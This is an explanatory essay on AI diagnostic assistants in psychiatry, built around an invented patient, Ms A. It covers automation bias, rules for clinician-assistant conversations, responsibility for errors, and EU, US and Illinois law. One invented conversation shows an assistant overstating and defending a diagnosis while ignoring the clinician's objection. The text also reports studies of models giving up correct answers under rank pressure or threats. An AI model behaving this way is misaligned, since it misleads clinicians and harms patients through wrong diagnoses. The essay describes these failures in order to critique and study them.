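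Noorani and colleagues prove that after T cases, the average error rate is at most ε + (1 + η)/(ηT), whatever the person does. With the same figures, the limit is about 7% after 1,000 cases but 26% after 100, so a small service would wait a long time for a useful guarantee. The proof also does not limit the length of the lists, so an assistant could avoid leaving out the right disorder by listing every disorder, which would not help anyone choose.

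The researchers tested the method on synthetic medical records, with GPT-4o-mini playing the physician, and then with 50 people who counted shapes in cluttered pictures. In one version of the counting task, people who started with the right answer abandoned it in 35.3% of trials when the AI left it out of its list, compared with 5.1% when the AI included it. In another, people who started without the right answer found it in 35.8% of trials when the AI listed it, compared with 6.4% when it did not. Some pictures may have misled both the AI and the person, so the AI's list may not explain the whole difference. But the results suggest that leaving out an answer can influence people much as arguing against it would.

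The main obstacle in psychiatry is the last step, because the software needs the correct diagnosis after every case. A service could use the diagnosis at discharge or after a year, but the guarantee would then cover agreement with that diagnosis, even when it is wrong.

### Two invented conversations about Ms A

In the first conversation, the assistant pushes the clinician towards one diagnosis. The clinician asks which diagnosis fits Ms A's notes, and the assistant replies that Ms A has bipolar II disorder, citing the week of little sleep, fast speech and heavy spending. It adds that clinicians often miss hypomania, that many people with bipolar II disorder drink heavily, and that an antidepressant alone could be risky. The clinician objects that Ms A may have been drinking that week. The assistant replies that drinking is common in bipolar II disorder and repeats its diagnosis. The clinician,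 who is running late, records that diagnosis.

The assistant first goes wrong in its opening answer, where it treats "little sleep" as a reduced need for sleep and overlooks the lack of evidence for raised mood or energy. Its general claims may be true, but they do not show that Ms A had a hypomanic episode. Its reply to the objection is worse, because it does not address whether alcohol caused the symptoms. The conversation could also have failed in the other direction. If the clinician had claimed 20 years' experience and insisted on major depression, the assistant might have apologised and agreed, again without anyone calling the sister.

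In the second conversation, the clinician says they favour major depression and asks what would distinguish it from bipolar II disorder. The assistant answers that Ms A's current symptoms cannot distinguish the two. It asks whether she felt rested after sleeping less that week, whether her mood and energy were unusually high, how many days this lasted, and whether she had been drinking or taking a stimulant.

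The clinician doesn't know and, with Ms A's agreement, calls her sister, who says that for six days Ms A got up at four, full of energy and unusually cheerful, and did not drink. When the clinician enters this, the assistant rates bipolar II disorder as more likely and lists the new facts that changed its answer. It then prompts the clinician to check whether the spending left serious debts or Ms A needed hospital treatment, since either could point to mania and bipolar I disorder.

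This conversation is better, but it could still go wrong. The clinician's question names only two diagnoses, so an assistant that answered it literally would not ask about alcohol and would miss the substance-induced disorder. The clinician might ask the sister a leading question, such as "She didn't need much sleep, did she?", and get the expected answer. The sister might not know about the drinking. The assistant would also receive only the clinician's summary of the call, so a mistake in the summary would look like new evidence.

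### Rules for the conversation

The experiments support some rules for these conversations better than others.

| Rule | Evidence for it | What remains to be tested |
|---|---|---|
| Save the assistant's first answer, and do not treat later agreement as confirmation | Models gave up correct answers without new facts (Zhu and colleagues; Manoranjan and colleagues) | Whether seeing the saved answer helps clinicians decide |
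| Leave the clinician's rank out of the conversation | Rank changed models' answers (Zhu and colleagues; Ping and colleagues) | Whether the assistant would then ignore more good advice from specialists |
| Keep the assistant's replies short | Shorter, slower replies were less persuasive to the public (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Whether clinicians notice more errors in short replies |
| Ask about missing facts before naming a diagnosis | Indirect | Whether it improves diagnoses |
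| Change an answer only on new evidence | Individual examples | How many valid corrections it would block |

Saving the first answer has the strongest support. It also suits the second-opinion arrangement, because Everett and colleagues found overlap between the assistant's lists and the physicians'.

The rule about new evidence is appealing but harder to get right. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe a model with a defence against pressure that keeps its diagnosis of malaria because the user has presented no new clinical evidence. In another example, a model without the defence abandons a correct answer after a supposed "Chief of Medicine" threatens to report the model. The defended model's reply is clearly better than giving in to a threat.

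But a clinician can be right without a new fact. Zhu and colleagues also took questions GPT-4o had first answered wrongly and gave it valid arguments for the correct answer, based on the same case. GPT-4o corrected itself in 93.5% of trials, compared with 19.6% when the physician only named the answer. An assistant that accepted only new facts would have rejected those corrections. If an assistant misread "little sleep" in Ms A's notes, her clinician should be able to correct it by pointing to the criterion.

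How much such corrections matter depends on who decides. In the earlier example with independent errors, the clinician and the assistant disagreed about 400 patients, and the assistant was right about 225 and the clinician about 175. If the assistant responded to arguments as GPT-4o did, it would give up about 70 of its correct diagnoses (225 × 0.312) and correct about 164 of its wrong ones (175 × 0.935), which would make it right about 319 of the 400. But in the advisory arrangement, the clinician already had the right diagnosis for those 164 patients. For the other 70, the assistant would have withdrawn the only warning that the clinician was wrong.

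A better rule would let the assistant change its answer when the clinician supplies a new fact or identifies a specific mistake, and require it to state which of these happened. The assistant would also keep its first answer visible beside the new one. A service could test this rule on past cases by raising the same objection with a new fact, with a valid argument about the existing facts, and with insistence alone. The test should also include flawed arguments, because a rule that lets the assistant accept good arguments also exposes it to ones that only sound good.

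## Who answers for the diagnosis

When a diagnosis turns out to be wrong, someone has to tell the patient, correct the record and perhaps pay compensation. If a clinician made the diagnosis, most people would expect the clinician to answer for it. An allocation arrangement is harder to defend, because nobody can usefully blame or sue a language model. But responsibility may not require a human to make the decision, as long as a person or an institution answers for it.

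### Blame, explanation and compensation

Suppose a hospital laboratory mixes up two blood samples. The technician may deserve the blame, but the doctor who ordered the test will probably explain the error to the patient, and the hospital will pay any compensation. If a machine had mixed up the samples, the doctor could still explain the error and the hospital could still pay, but it would be unclear who, if anyone, deserved the blame.

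The case for requiring a human to decide therefore rests on blame:

1. One can fairly be blamed only for what one could understand and change.
2. Clinicians can understand and change their own diagnoses, but often not an assistant's.
3. If the assistant decides, no clinician can fairly be blamed for its mistakes.
4. For every diagnosis, there should be someone who can fairly be blamed if it is wrong.
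5. A clinician should therefore make every diagnosis.

The first premise goes back at least to Aristotle, who excused people for acts they did under force or in ignorance. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used a similar idea to argue that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because nobody controls such a machine closely enough to deserve blame for what it does.

The gap is narrower than this suggests. A manager who bought an assistant without testing it on patients who drink heavily knew that the test was missing and could have arranged it. Someone who didn't know but could easily have found out also has a poor excuse.

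The fourth premise is doubtful too. A careful clinician can diagnose major depression in a patient who has not yet had a hypomanic episode, and nobody is to blame when the diagnosis later changes. The patient is still owed an explanation and a corrected record, and a service can provide both whether a clinician or an assistant made the diagnosis. But if a service lets an assistant decide, it has to name a person to do this, or the patient may get only a form letter.

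The first premise also creates a problem for the advisory arrangement, because it excuses a clinician who decides in name only.

### Two minutes to review a suggestion

Suppose Ms A's clinician has two minutes to approve or reject the assistant's 600-word report, which suggests major depression. Reading it at 240 words a minute takes two and a half minutes, and calling the sister might take ten. If the diagnosis is wrong because nobody made that call, the clinician could not have prevented the mistake in the time available, so under the first premise they have an excuse.

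Having only two minutes does not excuse the clinician entirely, because that is long enough to see that the report contains no answer about past mania and to write "provisional" instead of approving the diagnosis as established. The clinician can fairly be blamed for overstating the certainty of a diagnosis they had no time to check, but the service is to blame for the missing call if it gave them no way to ask for more time.

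van Zyl describes automation bias as an inappropriate transfer of responsibility from the psychologist's judgement to an algorithm. In practice, the judgement may move while the blame stays behind. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

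### Human oversight in European law

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems more strictly than others. The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the text as amended to 27 July 2026, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

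Awareness is a low standard, since doctors with AI training still followed wrong advice in the experiments. The Act also divides the duty to deal with automation bias unevenly between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines this division.

Article 14 does not require a human to make each decision. It generally forbids acting on a remote biometric identification until at least two people have separately confirmed the match, but it has no such rule for diagnosis. A service could therefore let an assistant diagnose some patients, as long as someone competent monitored it and could step in.

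The service also has duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article sets no minimum review time, but a service that allowed two minutes per review would struggle to argue that it had given enough support. The service must also normally keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is short for psychiatry, where a diagnosis may change years later, so the important parts of the logs belong in the patient's record.

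None of these duties applies yet to an assistant like Ms A's. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending law delayed most of the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, the 2028 date covers most medical devices that use AI. Software sold for diagnosing patients is normally a medical device, so 2028 is the relevant date for an assistant like Ms A's.

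In December 2025, the Commission proposed to exempt medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk rules while keeping the power to add specific requirements later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that the Council and the European Parliament agreed on 7 May 2026 to keep medical devices within the Act's full scope. The Commission can still limit the Act's application where the law on a product already contains equivalent AI requirements.

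The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may sooner affect how clinicians and the assistant share the decision. Its Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. When such a decision uses health data, the service generally needs the patient's explicit consent or a specific basis in law. A clinician's signature might not exempt a diagnosis from these rules. In a 2023 case on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning seems to fit a diagnosis that a clinician approves in two minutes, but nobody knows whether courts would apply it.

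### Reviewable advice in US law

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the Food and Drug Administration's current, final guidance on the exemption, which Congress created in 2016. The software has to meet four conditions, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the version issued on 29 January, gives in full:

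1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory tests.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations, and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

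An assistant that read Ms A's notes and gave her clinician a list of possible diagnoses could qualify. One of the FDA's examples is software that produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values for a professional to review and finalise. The FDA does not intend to regulate such software for offering a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". Three diagnoses are still plausible for Ms A, so an assistant that named only bipolar II disorder would probably not qualify. An assistant that analysed video of her expression would probably fail the first condition.

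The fourth condition is difficult for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software and what data it relies on, and that the output identify missing information. In one of its examples, software that ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies counts as a device because the clinician cannot read the full studies or see which ones best match the patient. An assistant that offered only a fluent rationale would give the clinician even less to review.

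The condition concerns what the software is intended to allow, not what happens in the clinic. The FDA excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. But Ms A's diagnosis is not urgent. Her clinician has two minutes because the service is busy, and the guidance does not clearly remove the exemption for that reason. Software could therefore reach her clinician without FDA review, on the assumption that the clinician will examine its advice, even when there is no time to do so.

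Software that fails the conditions can still be legal, but it counts as a device, which the FDA can regulate and may have to authorise before sale. An assistant would be a device if it replaced the clinician's judgement or gave its recommendations to patients.

### The Illinois law on AI in therapy

Illinois went further in August 2025 with *Public Act 104-0054*, which aims to ensure that qualified professionals deliver therapy and to protect the public from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems. According to the state regulator, IDFPR, the Act bars anyone from using AI for "mental health and therapeutic decision-making" but allows administrative and supplementary support (*Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois*, 2025). The law firm Baker Botts lists scheduling, billing, record-keeping and organising referrals as examples of such support. Violations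 can bring fines of up to $10,000.

The Act applies to diagnosis because its definition of therapy includes services to diagnose a person's mental health. It bars a licensed professional from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft recommendations if the professional reviews and approves them. It is unclear whether a chatbot may interview patients before an appointment, since a sympathetic question about low mood could count as therapeutic conversation.

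The Act appears to exclude physicians from its definition of licensed professionals. If so, these limits would apply to a psychologist or social worker who diagnosed Ms A, but not to a psychiatrist, although the risk to her would be the same.

| | Advisory | Second opinion | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for medical devices from August 2028 | Allowed, with human oversight | Allowed, with human oversight | Not barred if someone can oversee and override; the GDPR may require explicit consent |
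| US device law | Can be exempt if it meets all four conditions | Can be exempt on the same terms; a single diagnosis for an open case probably is not | A regulated device |
| Illinois Act, for the professionals it covers | Allowed if the professional reviews and approves | Allowed if the professional reviews and approves | Barred if the assistant decides |

None of the three laws requires the clinician to record a diagnosis before seeing the assistant's, so a service that wants independent opinions has to make that rule itself.

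### How jurors judge a clinician who overrules AI

These laws regulate the software and its use. A patient who sues a clinician in the United States usually must show that the clinician's care fell below what a reasonable professional would have provided, and a jury may decide whether it did.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose patient had come to harm. An AI system had recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, and the physician had followed or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who followed the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care had no similar advantage. Participants evidently gave some weight to the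 AI's advice as well as to normal practice.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025), mock jurors read about a radiologist who had failed to see a brain bleed or a cancer. For the brain bleed, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, 50% when the AI had missed the bleed too, and 73% when the AI had found it. Fewer sided with the patient when they also learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

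Both experiments used written summaries. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, see the evidence and discuss it with one another, so the percentages may be different in a trial. Psychiatry also differs from radiology, because a jury can look at a scan and a bleed is either present or absent, whereas two experts could disagree about whether Ms A's unusual week was hypomania.

The pattern is still a concern, because it gives clinicians a reason to follow advice they believe is wrong. Suppose an assistant suggests bipolar II disorder for 100 patients and is right about 30. A clinician who rejected all 100 suggestions would be right 70 times. But only the 30 patients whose diagnosis the clinician missed would have a reason to sue, and each jury would see a single case in which the assistant had been right. Showing a jury the false-alarm figures would give it some idea of the other 70.

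Developers may also have to pay compensation. Revised EU rules on product liability, which member states must apply by 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. A person harmed by software can claim from its manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless, but must show that the software was defective and caused the harm.

### Telling patients and asking for consent

Patients seem to expect clinicians to answer for mistakes made with AI. In *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care* (2024), Benda and colleagues surveyed 500 US adults. About half thought AI might benefit mental health care, and 82% said the health professional would be responsible if its use led to a misdiagnosis. Most also wanted to understand which factors had affected their own assessment. The participants came from the general public, so people with experience of psychosis or compulsory treatment may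 feel differently.

Patients can object to an AI assistant only if they know it is being used. The transparency rules in the EU's AI Act generally require developers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. These rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. They cover a chatbot that interviews Ms A, but not an assistant that only reads her notes. A separate duty to tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them applies only to the purposes listed in Annex III, which do not include ordinary psychiatric diagnosis.

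Illinois relies more on consent. The law firm HeplerBroom advises providers to get written consent that explains how and why they use AI. It also points out that the Act covers anyone serving Illinois residents, wherever the provider is based.

Ms A would not learn much from signing a general consent form. She might be happy for an assistant to summarise her notes but not to choose her diagnosis, so a service should ask about the two separately. It should also offer an alternative to the assistant that doesn't put her at the back of the queue. Agreeing to the assistant's use does not make her responsible for its mistakes.

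### When the patient brings a diagnosis from a chatbot

Patients, too, may not disclose their chatbot use to clinicians. Kahlon and colleagues describe a national US survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025, about 19% of whom had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those users, 92% found the advice at least somewhat helpful, but 63% had told nobody about it. Users were also more likely than non-users to have discussed their mental health with a physician in the previous six months (adjusted odds ratio 1.89), so some probably saw a clinician who didn't know about their chatbot use.

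These figures show what young people choose to use, not what they would accept from a psychiatric service. A diagnosis in a medical record is much harder to ignore than advice from a chatbot.

The review recommends that clinicians ask about chatbots as a normal part of the assessment, start with what the patient found helpful before raising concerns, and invite the patient to bring in the conversations. This is expert advice, and nobody has yet shown that it improves outcomes, but it takes little effort to follow.

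Suppose Ms A arrives convinced that she has bipolar II disorder because a chatbot told her so. Her clinician should not count the chatbot's suggestion as another opinion in favour of the diagnosis, or hold it against her. The useful evidence is what she typed before the chatbot suggested a diagnosis, because its framing is less likely to have influenced those words. If she had used the chatbot during the week her sister remembers, messages sent at four in the morning could show that she was awake, but not whether she felt rested.

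A patient's conversations with a chatbot are sometimes evidence of illness. A 2026 review that Kahlon and colleagues cite collected 26 apparent cases of psychosis in people who used chatbots heavily. Case reports cannot show that the chatbots caused the psychosis, but they suggest that a clinician who never asks about chatbot use could miss a delusion that the patient has described to a chatbot at length.

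### Contesting a label

A psychiatric diagnosis can harm a patient even when the treatment does not. Relatives or employers may treat the patient differently, and a doctor may attribute a physical symptom to the mental disorder. The label can also have legal effects, for example in the United States, where a diagnosis of bipolar disorder disqualifies a pilot from an ordinary medical certificate. Once the label is in the record, other clinicians copy it, and an assistant that reads the record may treat each copy as further evidence.

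Ms A might therefore want to challenge a diagnosis of bipolar II disorder. The European Commission's *Article 86* would let a person ask for an explanation of what part an AI system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. But it applies only to systems listed in Annex III, which excludes an assistant regulated only as a medical device. It also applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, and AlgoSoc explains that this includes the GDPR. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions would help Ms A most if the assistant had decided alone, and least if a clinician had really considered its advice.

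US patients can ask for a correction under the federal health privacy rules. The provider may refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete, but the patient can then add a statement of disagreement that goes with the disputed entry in future disclosures.

These rights are more useful for correcting a wrong date than for challenging a judgement. A clinician may also take a psychiatric patient's disagreement as a sign that they lack insight into their illness, which makes it harder for them to be believed. Ms A would have a better chance of challenging her diagnosis successfully if her record listed the evidence for it. She could then use her own experience to dispute the claim that she needed less sleep, without having to argue about the definition of hypomania.

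### Ms A's clinician overrules the assistant and is wrong

Suppose Ms A's clinician records major depression before opening the assistant's answer, which puts bipolar II disorder first. The clinician keeps the original diagnosis, enters it as established, and prescribes an antidepressant alone. Four months later, Ms A has five days of high energy and unusual cheerfulness on very little sleep. The antidepressant could have caused this. But another psychiatrist calls Ms A's sister, who describes the same pattern in the earlier week, when Ms A was sober and not taking medication. The diagnosis changes to bipolar II disorder.

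The record of the first appointment should contain enough to judge the decision by what the clinician knew at the time.

| Entry | What it should show for Ms A |
|---|---|
| Both first answers, with times | Clinician: major depression. Assistant, opened afterwards: bipolar II disorder first, major depression second |
| Facts available to each | Both had the sister's account; neither knew whether Ms A had felt rested or been drinking |
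| Reason for overruling | "Ms A remembers an ordinary good week" |
| What would change the diagnosis | Confirmation of high energy while sober |
| Next step | Who will call the sister, and by what date |
| Conditions | Version of the assistant, and how long the clinician had |

If the clinician had half an hour and nobody called the sister, the clinician deserves blame for calling the diagnosis established when they knew an important fact was missing and could have found it out. Disagreeing with the assistant was not the fault, since its suggestion might have rested on a misreading of "little sleep".

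If the clinician did call, and the sister mistakenly said that Ms A had been drinking all week, the clinician was wrong but not at fault. Ms A still deserves an explanation. If the service allowed two minutes per patient and discouraged calls, its managers deserve most of the blame. The developer bears little blame here, unless its software hid the reason for the suggestion or had raised so many false alarms that clinicians had learned to ignore it.

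In a second-opinion arrangement, the service should also have had a way to settle the disagreement, such as sending it to another psychiatrist. If the clinician had to settle it alone, the service would be at fault. In an allocation arrangement, the service answers for the rule that sent Ms A to the clinician. If the rule had sent her to the assistant and the assistant had been wrong, the service would also answer for the diagnosis, and the clinician it had named in advance would have to explain it to her.

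Clinicians may fear that a record of their disagreements with the assistant will help a patient sue them, but a written reason can also protect a clinician who overruled the assistant sensibly. If clinicians could choose which disagreements to save, they would have an incentive to leave out the awkward ones, so the software should save both the clinician's and the assistant's answers for every patient.

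Ms A should have heard about the disagreement at the first appointment, not in court. Her clinician could have told her that major depression seemed more likely but bipolar II disorder was still possible, and explained which changes in sleep and energy to report. She and her sister might then have called the clinic on the second day of the new episode.
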